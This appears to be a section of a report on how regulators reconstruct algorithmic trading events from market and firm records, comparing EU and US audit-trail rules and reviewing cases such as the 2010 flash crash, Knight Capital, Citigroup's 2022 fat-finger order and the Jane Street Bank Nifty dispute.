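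Firms that buy or rent their algorithms remain fully responsible for them. ESMA expects their contracts to give them access to data, test documents and records, and to let them suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A trading firm could probably get such terms from a specialist vendor, but it may find this harder with a large AI company that sells the same model to millions of customers. If that company updates the model without telling the firm, the firm can't record the change.

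ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and AI trading is currently outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. It wants supervisors to look at how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessments. It also concludes that trading algorithms should be explainable, reasoning that RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of them. That requirement is weak support for the conclusion, since a compliance officer can understand how language models work in general without knowing why one of them sold a particular stock.

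### How well firms keep these records

Some evidence on practice comes from the UK, which kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In August 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since its last review in 2018. Most firms had complete inventories of their algorithms, and many of the inventories described what each algorithm was supposed to do.

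The weaknesses were in areas that matter for reconstruction. Some firms had poorly defined procedures for testing their algorithms against exchanges' systems, which sometimes led to poor record keeping. Some inventories didn't list who was approved to operate an algorithm. Most firms had a clear definition of a material change, but some had no clearly documented one, and a firm without a definition can't show that its change log is complete. Some firms using third-party algorithms had little technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them.

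A few firms had found ways around the problem of defining a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not. Others checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Both practices would suit an AI manager, because a one-word edit to its prompt can matter more than a month of work on the surrounding code.

The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations with two firms. An attestation is a firm's formal assurance that it has made or will make improvements. Ten firms is a small sample, and algorithmic trading is their whole business. Ordinary asset managers that have just started using AI probably keep no better records.

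### Clocks, retention periods and pending changes

The European Commission adopted new clock rules in June 2025, and they took effect on March 2, 2026, when the old standard lapsed, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. Firms must check at least once a year that they can trace their timestamps back to official time. Clocks in systems where people negotiate trades by voice are allowed to be off by up to a second.

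The 2017 standard required clocks to be accurate to within 100 microseconds for high-frequency firms and one millisecond for most other electronic trading. The new standard also sets accuracy by type of trading. Under the 2017 tolerances, timestamps from two ordinary brokers would show which order came first if they were more than two milliseconds apart. For two US brokers, the gap must be more than 100 milliseconds.

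| Record | Rule | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders and transactions | MiFIR, Article 25 | Investment firms | Five years | In force |
| Tests, software changes, yearly validation | RTS 6 | Firms that trade by algorithm | None given in RTS 6 | In force since 2018, with ESMA guidance from February 2026 |
| Detailed order records | RTS 6, Annex II | High-frequency firms | Five years | In force since 2018 |
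| Orders on a venue | RTS 24 | Trading venues | Five years | In force; ESMA proposed no changes in 2025 |
| Trade reports with algorithm codes | RTS 22 | Firms report to national regulators | Five years for the firm's underlying data | In force; ESMA proposed a wider overhaul in 2026 |
| Evidence of clock accuracy | 2025 clock standard | Venues and the firms that trade on them | None given in the clock articles | In force since March 2026 |

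In its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), ESMA decided against amending RTS 22 and RTS 24 separately because much of the burden on firms comes from reporting under several regimes. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on the call for evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), ESMA now favors a "report once" system, in which a firm would send its data once for securities trades, derivatives and securities lending.

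Some of the shorter-term proposals would weaken the audit trail a little. ESMA would require firms to correct reports going back three years instead of five, and would discourage national regulators from acting on errors in certain RTS 22 fields, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. Fields that nobody checks usually become less reliable. The next steps depend on legislation that the EU is still negotiating, according to *ESMA* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS.

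### The fund managers these rules miss

MiFID II exempts pension funds, collective investment funds and the managers of both, including most companies that run mutual funds or hedge funds. These companies don't have to keep RTS 6 records or submit trade reports, no matter how much of their trading an algorithm decides.

A fund manager that is itself a member of an exchange or similar venue is an exception and must follow the rules on algorithmic trading. Some other managers send orders to the exchange electronically under a broker's membership. The broker must then record and monitor those orders, and if the manager isn't a MiFID II firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for compliance. The broker can control the orders that reach it but is poorly placed to keep a history of another firm's AI model.

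So the identifier in the Paris example depended on who ran the AI manager. If a public pension fund runs the manager itself, the broker leaves field 57 blank, because nobody at the broker made the investment decision. The report names the fund as the seller and SLICE-3 as the executing algorithm. AICM-07 doesn't appear, even though the model, the decision and the trades are the same.

### European and US records compared

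The table compares CAT with the European records on the six questions an investigator might ask about the sale. The European column applies if MiFID II covers the firm running the AI manager.

| Question | CAT | European records |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades, linked across exchanges and brokers | The same kinds of events, held separately by venues and firms |
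| Who acted? | A customer code; the broker has the name | The client, plus the person or algorithm that decided and the one that executed |
| Which system and version acted? | At most, a mark showing that the broker used an algorithm | Algorithm codes, and the firm's record of material changes |
| What did it know? | Public prices, which investigators match to orders by time | No record of inputs; high-frequency firms record the time of the decision |
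| Why did it act? | Nothing | A general description of the strategy, if the regulator asks for one |
| Would it act the same way again? | Nothing | Results of tests before deployment |

CAT is better for establishing what happened because it links the whole sale in a single database, while a European regulator may need data from several venues, firms and countries. Europe requires more accurate clocks for most brokers, which helps establish the sequence of events, and it requires order data to be kept for longer. Four years after the sale, a European venue would still have to produce its records, while CAT might have deleted its entries.

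Europe's main advantage is on the third question. A regulator there can find out which algorithm made the decision and ask for its change history, though it may not be able to get the version that traded. The advantage shrinks over the last three questions, because a description of a strategy doesn't explain a particular sale, and tests of an earlier version may not predict what a later one would do. If an exempt pension fund made the decision, even the algorithm's name would be missing, and a European investigator would have to start, as an American one does, by asking the fund what it had kept.

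## What have investigators reconstructed from market-wide records?

Regulators have used market-wide records to reconstruct two sudden price swings, a stock mania, a front-running scheme and an alleged manipulation of an Indian share index. They could usually establish who traded what and when, but they needed other evidence, such as interviews, emails and phone records, to explain why. Some of their explanations are still disputed.

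### The crash of May 6, 2010

US stock prices collapsed and recovered in a little over half an hour that afternoon. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, a report in the trade publication FOW. The collapse started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

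The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. They published preliminary findings on May 18 and a final report on September 30, just under five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the report, attributed the delay to combining the stock data. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so the CFTC had all the E-mini data within weeks. Stocks trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine their data. Berman said that with a consolidated audit trail, he could have given his speech a few months earlier.

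The people who supplied the data warned the SEC that nobody could reconstruct the day's trading to the millisecond. The staff mostly grouped events by the minute instead, which was precise enough to show that buyers disappeared from the futures market some minutes before they disappeared from the stock market. The shortage of buyers in stocks therefore couldn't have caused the one in futures. A clock error of 50 milliseconds wouldn't change that finding, though Berman acknowledged that the staff may have missed brief events within a minute.

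The timeline below combines Berman's figures with the staff report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length.

| Eastern time | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | Buy orders for about 100,000 E-mini contracts are waiting |
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 p.m. | Buy orders for about 15,000 contracts remain |
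| 2:45:28 p.m. | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:51 p.m. | The fund company finishes selling |
| 2:40 to 3:00 p.m. | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop |

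Traders watching the E-mini at the time would have seen a steady number of orders close to the current price through most of the afternoon, and a narrow gap between the best buying and selling prices. Investigators saw the collapse only in the full order book, which includes orders at prices further away. A reconstruction of what a trading system knew therefore has to use the data that system received, which may differ considerably from the complete record.

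### The official explanation

The staff report gave the 75,000-contract sale a leading role. The fund company sold the futures as a hedge, to offset some of its losses on the stocks it owned if the market fell. Its automated program aimed to sell 9 percent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

If 100,000 contracts had traded in the previous minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next one. If trading then doubled, it would try to sell 18,000, even if nobody new wanted to own the contracts. The staff report describes a similar pattern. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought from the program and then began selling to one another. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.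 The program responded to the extra trading by selling faster. It finished in 19 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the same firm had needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

Market records could supply much of this account, including a rough estimate of the 9 percent. The staff presumably learned from the fund company or its broker that the company was hedging and that nobody had set a price limit for the program, since market records couldn't show either fact.

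The records showed that buyers had left the market, but SEC staff had to ask traders why they had stopped buying stocks. From June to mid-August, teams of 20 or more employees conducted interviews that lasted several hours each, at times three or four in a day. Berman recounted that traders said prices were moving too fast, their systems had reached risk limits, and they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. The staff had expected to hear about conflicting exchange rules. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 percent one minute and 36 percent the next, because almost nobody trusted the market enough to buy.

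The interviews worked because someone at each firm understood the limits in its software and, in many cases, had decided to stop. If several AI capital managers had stopped buying at the same moment, their funds' staff might not have been able to tell the SEC why.

### How the same records supported other explanations

CME Group, which runs the E-mini's exchange, disputed the weight the report gave to one customer's order. CME Group (2010) replied that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was selling. News reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a US fund company, which also denied disrupting the market.

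Yet the staff report described the same sale as the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year. Both descriptions are accurate, because CME was comparing the sale with total volume, which counts a contract every time it changes hands. If two firms trade the same 100 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 1,000 to the volume, but neither firm's position changes. The fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts without buying them back that day, so others had to be willing to keep them. The change in position therefore seems the better guide to how much pressure the sale put on prices.

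Kirilenko and colleagues give the best evidence on who was willing to hold the contracts. They used the exchange's records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before it, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Each record identified the buyer's and seller's accounts, the time to the nearest second, the order behind the trade, and which side had been waiting in the order book. Sequence numbers showed which trades came first within the same second.

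The records didn't include the type of trader behind each account, so the researchers inferred this from its trading. They classified an account as an intermediary if it traded actively but ended each of the three earlier days with almost no net position and always stayed close to that level. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. The fund company was trying to sell more than 13 times what both groups could absorb at those limits. While prices were falling, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fund company's program sold about 35,000 in almost the same period, so without it the other long-term traders would have been roughly in balance. This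 fits the official account well but doesn't prove it, because nobody can know how the others would have traded if the fund company had stayed out.

The timing is harder to fit into that account. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It then sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or roughly 6,700 a minute, while the price was rising. If heavy selling alone caused the fall, the faster selling should have made it worse. The staff report's explanation is that buyers had come back after the pause. This is plausible, but it means buyers' confidence mattered at least as much as the size of the order.

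Researchers studying the same trades also changed their emphasis between drafts. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), in an early draft of *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders' responses to the selling had "exacerbated market volatility". The version a journal accepted in 2016 emphasizes that these traders followed much the same pattern while prices fell as they had on the previous days. Both statements can be true, since ordinary behavior can do unusual damage in a market with few buyers, but the draft would probably lead readers to blame high-frequency traders more. The final version also says that its analysis of holdings and prices can't establish causes, because each affects the other.

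Kirilenko and colleagues summarize other critics' points. The market data company Nanex argued that the fund company's program never sent orders priced to trade immediately, so it sold only when buyers accepted its prices. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's own trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. They suggested that the usual link between the prices of E-minis and a large S&P 500 fund may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found warning signs in the balance of buying and selling for hours before the crash, which would make the big sale a trigger in an already fragile market.

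The disagreement about market orders is factual, so order records ought to settle it. But few outsiders could check them, because account-level data are confidential, and the CFTC reviewed even the published study before its release.

### Sarao and the orders that never traded

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with manipulating the market, including on the day of the crash. The 2010 staff report had not mentioned him.

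Prosecutors said Sarao used software to place several very large sell orders a little above the current price. The software moved the orders as the price moved, so they stayed in view but almost never traded. Other traders saw what looked like a lot of people waiting to sell, and lowered their own prices. On May 6, according to the charges, these orders at times made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell orders in the E-mini book, and the software changed them more than 19,000 times before Sarao canceled them.

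The account-level study could not have found this. Its data covered only trades, so it included anything Sarao bought or sold that day but none of the orders he canceled. In 2010 the exchange had records of the canceled orders and had already questioned Sarao about his trading, but the staff report focused on why buyers had vanished, and Sarao's orders were to sell.

Sarao's order records showed thousands of changes and cancellations, which many honest traders also make. To show that he had never meant to trade, prosecutors used emails in which he asked programmers for software that would help keep his orders from being filled. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

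Sarao's guilty plea to spoofing doesn't establish that he caused the crash. The CFTC said only that he had contributed to an order imbalance that was one of the conditions behind it. His program ran from late morning until about 1:40 p.m. Chicago time (2:40 p.m. Eastern), so it was off for the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later examined the whole order book at millisecond precision and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the 2010 explanation consistent with the data. Their work is probably the most detailed test of the two explanations, but it relies on a simulation to estimate what would have happened without the large sale.

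### A price swing with no clear cause

On October 15, 2014, US Treasury prices rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes, starting at 9:33 a.m. The ten-year Treasury yield, which falls when the bond's price rises, ranged over 0.37 percentage points that day but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level, according to the law firm Proskauer. The move was striking for a $12.7 trillion market that investors use as a safe haven.

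Staff from five US agencies spent almost nine months investigating Treasury trading on October 15, 2014. They used confidential data from both the bond and futures markets, according to the SEC's *Release of Joint Staff Report on October 15, 2014* (2015). Unlike the E-mini researchers, they sorted accounts by the kind of organization that owned them, so they didn't have to infer from an account's trades whether it belonged to a bank or a high-speed trading firm.

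The staff found that trading firms using their own money did more than half of the trading during the 12 minutes. These firms kept quoting prices throughout but offered to trade smaller amounts, while banks that dealt in Treasuries widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or pulled back. Trading volume was the highest on record. Weak US retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but they weren't nearly bad enough to explain a move of that size.

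The report said its analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement." *Just Released* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, also described a rapid price move and reversal without a clear cause.

The staff had little data on individual trades between banks and their customers, which happened away from the electronic markets. Since 2017, brokers have had to report Treasury trades to FINRA, so a similar investigation today would start with more information. But there may have been no single cause to find. Hundreds of firms, each following a reasonable rule, could have reacted to one another until the price moved a long way. The 2014 staff had no enormous order to build an explanation around, as the 2010 investigators did. The two events may really have differed in this way, or a conspicuous order may make an explanation look more complete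 than it is.

### Front-running in CAT data

Regulators have had an easier time with cases in which the same people repeatedly trade in the same suspicious way. In December 2022 the SEC accused Lawrence Billimek, an employee of a large asset manager, of telling a retired trader, Alan Williams, which stocks the firm was about to buy or sell. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) calls this an insider trading and front-running scheme. Front-running means trading ahead of a large order to profit from the price change it will cause.

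If the employer was going to buy a stock, Williams bought it first, waited for the employer's purchases to push the price up, and sold, often within minutes. He could also bet that a stock's price would fall before the employer sold it. The Department of Justice, which brought a parallel criminal case, counted more than a thousand such trades between 2016 and 2022.

The SEC said its staff used CAT to uncover Williams's trading and work out how he profited. It put the proceeds at more than $47 million. CAT suits this kind of case because the two sets of orders went through different brokers. An investigator who had only the records of Williams's broker would have seen what looked like very successful day trading. For the years before brokers began joining CAT in 2020, the evidence must have come from older sources such as blue sheets.

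In the invented sale from earlier sections, CAT could show that somebody sold the same stock short a few minutes before the fund's parent order reached its broker. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. One such trade would mean little, because many people sell stocks every minute. But if the same customer had sold before ten of the fund's sales and bought before ten of its purchases, luck would be a poor explanation, because someone guessing the direction at random would be right all 20 times in only about one in a million attempts.

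Repeated trades can be good evidence that someone had inside information, but they don't show how the person got it. The criminal case addressed this with evidence that Billimek had used prepaid, unregistered phones to hide his contact with Williams. Both men later pleaded guilty. If an AI manager's plans leaked, investigators would need to look for the channel in the fund's access logs and in any outside service the manager had sent its plans to.

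### GameStop and the limits of a complete record

SEC staff also used CAT data to study GameStop, a video game retailer whose share price rose from about $17 in early January 2021 to a peak of $483 on January 28. Small investors had encouraged one another on social media to buy the stock, and several professional funds had sold it short. When the price rises, short sellers may have to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further. Much of the press had attributed the rise to this process, called a short squeeze.

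The staff's October 2021 report tested that explanation by looking at what short sellers bought. They did buy shares to close their positions, and at times this probably pushed the price up. But their purchases were a small fraction of all buying, and the price stayed high long after the effect of those purchases should have faded. Meanwhile the number of accounts trading the stock on a single day had gone from under 10,000 at the start of January to nearly 900,000 on January 27. (One person can have accounts at several brokers, so the number of people was probably lower.)

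The staff also considered whether there was a "gamma squeeze", in which investors buy options that pay off if the stock rises, and the firms that sold the options protect themselves by buying the stock, which pushes its price up. They found no evidence of one, and no sign that individual clearing firms persistently failed to deliver GameStop shares, though many small investors still suspect hidden abusive short selling.

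Here, market data ruled out a cause, or at least showed that it was much less important. The staff concluded that enthusiasm for the stock, not short sellers' purchases, had kept the price up for weeks. They left open whether the buyers believed in the company or wanted to hurt the short sellers, a difference that doesn't appear in CAT's records of their purchases.

CAT did not obviously make the work faster. The GameStop report came out almost nine months after the peak, which is longer than the 2010 report took without CAT. The comparison is rough, because CAT was still incomplete in 2021 and the GameStop report did not follow a market-wide crash. Berman had expected a consolidated trail to save months, but after assembling the data, investigators still have to interpret it and agree on what to publish.

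### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

In India's case against Jane Street, a large US trading firm, the two sides agree on most of the trades but give opposite accounts of their purpose. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order accusing the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI temporarily barred the firm from the market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, about $567 million, in alleged illegal gains. Jane Street put the money in escrow, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month.

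SEBI analyzed Jane Street's trading in shares, futures and options from January 2023 to March 2025. Its main example was January 17, 2024. That morning, SEBI said, Jane Street bought about 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and their futures, which held the index up. At the same time, it built a position in index options that would profit if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. SEBI calculated that the firm lost 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.3 billion on the options.

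Jane Street says this was index arbitrage, which is legal and common. The price of an index option implies a value for the index, and so do the prices of the shares in it. When the two values differ, a trader can buy whichever is cheap and sell whichever is expensive, which tends to bring the values back together. Someone doing this would buy shares and bet against the index through options on the same morning, as SEBI describes.

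The relative size of the two positions is probably the most useful evidence for distinguishing the two accounts. In a plain arbitrage, the positions should roughly balance, so the trader gains or loses little whether the index rises or falls. SEBI calculated that Jane Street's options position was equivalent to more than seven times its position in shares and futures, so the firm stood to gain a great deal from a fall. This seriously weakens the simplest version of the firm's defense, but it isn't conclusive, because a firm can reasonably hold a large options position for one reason and do some arbitrage alongside it. The strategy's code, its instructions, and staff messages from that morning would be more useful, because they could show what the traders intended or what the software was designed to do.

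Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal and has denied there that it manipulated the market, Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported in October. It also told the tribunal that earlier surveillance reports by India's National Stock Exchange and by SEBI itself had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If it described the reports fairly, officials with access to much the same trading data have disagreed about whether the data shows manipulation.

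Much of the recent argument is over who gets to see the records. Jane Street has its own orders, but to argue that it didn't move the index, it needs to know what other traders were doing. It asked for order logs and details of the traders on the other side of its trades. Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026) reports that in early October the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had shared beyond its legal duty. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing the request on October 21 and reserved its decision. No ruling had emerged by early December, so the tribunal had not yet decided which records the firm may use or whether it manipulated the index.

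A public fund whose AI manager faced a similar accusation would also need market data from the regulator to show that another trader had moved the price. A complete record of its own system's inputs and outputs would not be enough.

### What market data could and couldn't answer

People who work with these records often say that investigators can use market data to establish who acted and in what order, but need other evidence to establish cause and intent. The cases mostly support this, though in some the data were not enough to establish order or identity, and in others they were enough to establish cause or intent.

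The order of events was the most reliable part of the reconstructions. Even in 2010, with separate databases and poorly matched clocks, investigators could show that the shortage of buyers had moved from futures to stocks. They could not have ordered individual stock orders by the millisecond, but this finding did not require that precision.

Investigators were less certain about who the traders were. Market data identified accounts, and investigators had to work out what kind of trader was behind each one from its behavior or from information about its owner. They also had to know which accounts to examine. The exchange had Sarao's orders all along, but the official report on the crash left him out.

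Investigators could use market data to rule out some explanations. It showed that the stock market hadn't started the 2010 crash and that short sellers' purchases hadn't kept GameStop's price up. The data was much weaker for proving that a particular order had caused a price move, because that depends on what would have happened without the order, and nobody can rerun a market. An investigator might be able to rerun a single AI manager if the fund had kept the right version and inputs.

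A repeated pattern of trades in market data could also support a finding about intent, but only if an innocent trader would have behaved differently. Williams's trades meet this condition because someone without inside information would not have kept trading ahead of the same fund in the right direction. Repetition is less helpful in the Jane Street case because a firm doing honest arbitrage would also make similar trades whenever the same price difference appeared.

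Investigators could use market data to answer two of the six questions about a trading decision: what happened and, with some work, who acted. They could partly answer what a trader could have known, because the data included public prices, and why the trader acted, because the data could make some motives unlikely. They could not tell from the data which version of a system was running or whether that system would do the same thing again. The 2010 investigators knew about the 9 percent rule only because the program was simple enough for someone to describe.

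## What have firms' own records shown after trading systems failed?

When a trading system fails, investigators examine the firm's own code, logs and emails to find the fault. Regulators have published findings on five such failures. All five firms settled, so no court tested the findings.

| Case | What went wrong | Records that explained it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A server ran code the firm had retired | The code on the servers and its history | A check of what each server was running |
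| Citigroup, 2022 | A trader entered a vastly oversized order | Logs of entries, warnings and overrides | Tests across connected systems, and a review of an old limit |
| AXA Rosenberg, 2007–2009 | A coding error disabled part of a risk model | A comparison of two model versions, and staff accounts | An honest record of the error |
| Two Sigma, 2021–2023 | A researcher allegedly altered approved models | A comparison of the models' forecasts | Control over changes to parameters |
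| JPMorgan, penalties in 2024 | Orders never reached the surveillance systems | The trading venues' order data | A check that all the data had arrived |

### The server that Knight Capital missed

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. Its order router split each customer's order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the router began trading huge quantities of stock that no customer had asked for. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the cause was a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order.

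1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the share counter to another point in the router's code. Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop, but nobody retested it.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to handle small investors' orders for a New York Stock Exchange program. It meant this code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
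4. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work.
5. On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg.

If a customer had ordered 500 shares, Power Peg would have bought them and kept buying. Another part of Knight's system identified the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached the router. Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, in roughly 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million on the resulting positions.

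Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, a separate batch of early orders caused an internal system to send staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The wording might have reassured anyone who did, since Knight wanted Power Peg disabled. The emails later proved that the problem had existed for an hour and a half before the losses began.

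Once the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions had come from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and nothing stopped the router when the position exceeded it.

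Staff then guessed wrong about the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers immediately started running Power Peg too, which made the losses worse. That they failed in the same way as the eighth server once they lost the new code leaves little doubt about what had gone wrong.

To find the cause, investigators needed the code on each server and its history back to 2003. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on the router. A list of the version running on each server would have quickly exposed the mistake, and the SEC thought a simple written double-check could have prevented the failure. The change records that RTS 6 now requires in Europe might not have helped, since a firm can record who approved a change without checking that it reached every machine. A fund could make the same mistake with an AI manager if it changed the prompt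 on seven servers but left the old one on the eighth.

Knight had made a related mistake ten months earlier. After a weekend exercise in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data when the market opened on Monday and quoted real prices based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It tightened the controls on that system but didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC also found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

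Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

### What Citigroup's trader saw and clicked

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth roughly $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the times of some events to the second.

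| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader starts entering the order |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides all those that the software allows a trader to override |
| 08:56:40 | The selling algorithm starts, and within six seconds a monitoring screen has 284 alerts about large orders |
| 09:07 | The trader checks a risk system and sees a large, growing bet against European shares |
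| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A separate monitoring team emails the desk that should have been watching the alerts |

By the time the trader canceled, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Market records could show the sales, but nobody outside the bank could have seen that the original basket was more than 300 times as large as the amount sold.

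Citigroup's records also show why the trader didn't notice the mistake sooner. The trader checked the order's value in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

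The pop-up made things worse because only 18 of its 711 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override warnings without reading the rest. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and some investment firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. These stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 646 were soft warnings. The one about the total value of the basket would have been the most useful on the list, but it gave no figure because of the same missing data.

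The next screen did show a total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The first mistake was easy to miss, but accepting that total on a trade meant to be worth $58 million is harder to explain.

The regulators knew how the pop-up worked, which fields had lost their data and what limits applied that morning, so they could work out what the trader had seen before dismissing hundreds of warnings. They put much of the blame on the bank's controls. If they had only had a log of the clicks, they might have blamed the trader alone. Similarly, if an employee had to approve an AI manager's sale of 2,000,000 shares, the word "approved" in a log would mean little unless the fund also kept a record of what the employee saw when approving it.

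The FCA reports that the trader didn't scroll through the warnings. An ordinary log of clicks wouldn't show this, so the regulator probably learned it from more detailed software records or from the trader. Even a record of scrolling couldn't show whether someone read the text.

Citigroup also kept a good record of a serious error, but the people who needed it at the time either ignored it or never received it. The team that normally watched the alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on the 284 alerts about large orders. That desk spent part of the morning phoning trading desks and checking news services to find out why the market was falling. Another team's monitoring software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

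One of the relevant settings had been out of date for two years. Citigroup's software suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the limit from 5 percent to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident. The FCA concluded that a 5 percent limit would have suspended more of the orders. The increase may well have been sensible in March 2020, so recording who made it and why wouldn't have helped much, but setting a date to reconsider it would have helped more.

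Citigroup had also introduced a hard limit on the total value of a basket at its New York desk in 2013, but not in London. Such a limit would have stopped the whole order. The bank tested each of its systems separately, and the Prudential Regulation Authority thought tests that followed an order from one system to the next could have exposed gaps like this.

The bank had already lost $2.7 million in May 2018 because its monitoring tool didn't link related orders. A client wanted to buy and sell the same number of shares at the same closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too big. Staff split the buy order and resubmitted part of it in time for the close, but didn't notice the rejected sell order until the closing auction was over. They needed to know that the two orders were related, as well as that each had been rejected.

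The two regulators fined Citigroup's London broker a total of about £61.6 million.

### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a computer model that made investment decisions with little human involvement. This case is the closest of these to a fund run by an AI manager, although people wrote the model's rules and could inspect them.

One part of AXA Rosenberg's model measured risk, and another, the optimizer, used those measurements to recommend a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model that gave some measurements in percentages and others in decimals, so the optimizer had to convert the decimals before comparing them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), a programming error kept the conversion from happening. A risk of 4 percent sent as 0.04 would have looked like 0.04 percent,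 a hundredth of its real size. The optimizer therefore gave far too little weight to risks that many stocks share, such as trouble in a particular industry.

The firm had run simulations before introducing the new version, but the simulations didn't reveal the error, and nobody independent had checked the code. Clients complained that their portfolios held too much in certain industries. An employee found the cause in June 2009 while comparing the 2007 version with a newer one still in development.

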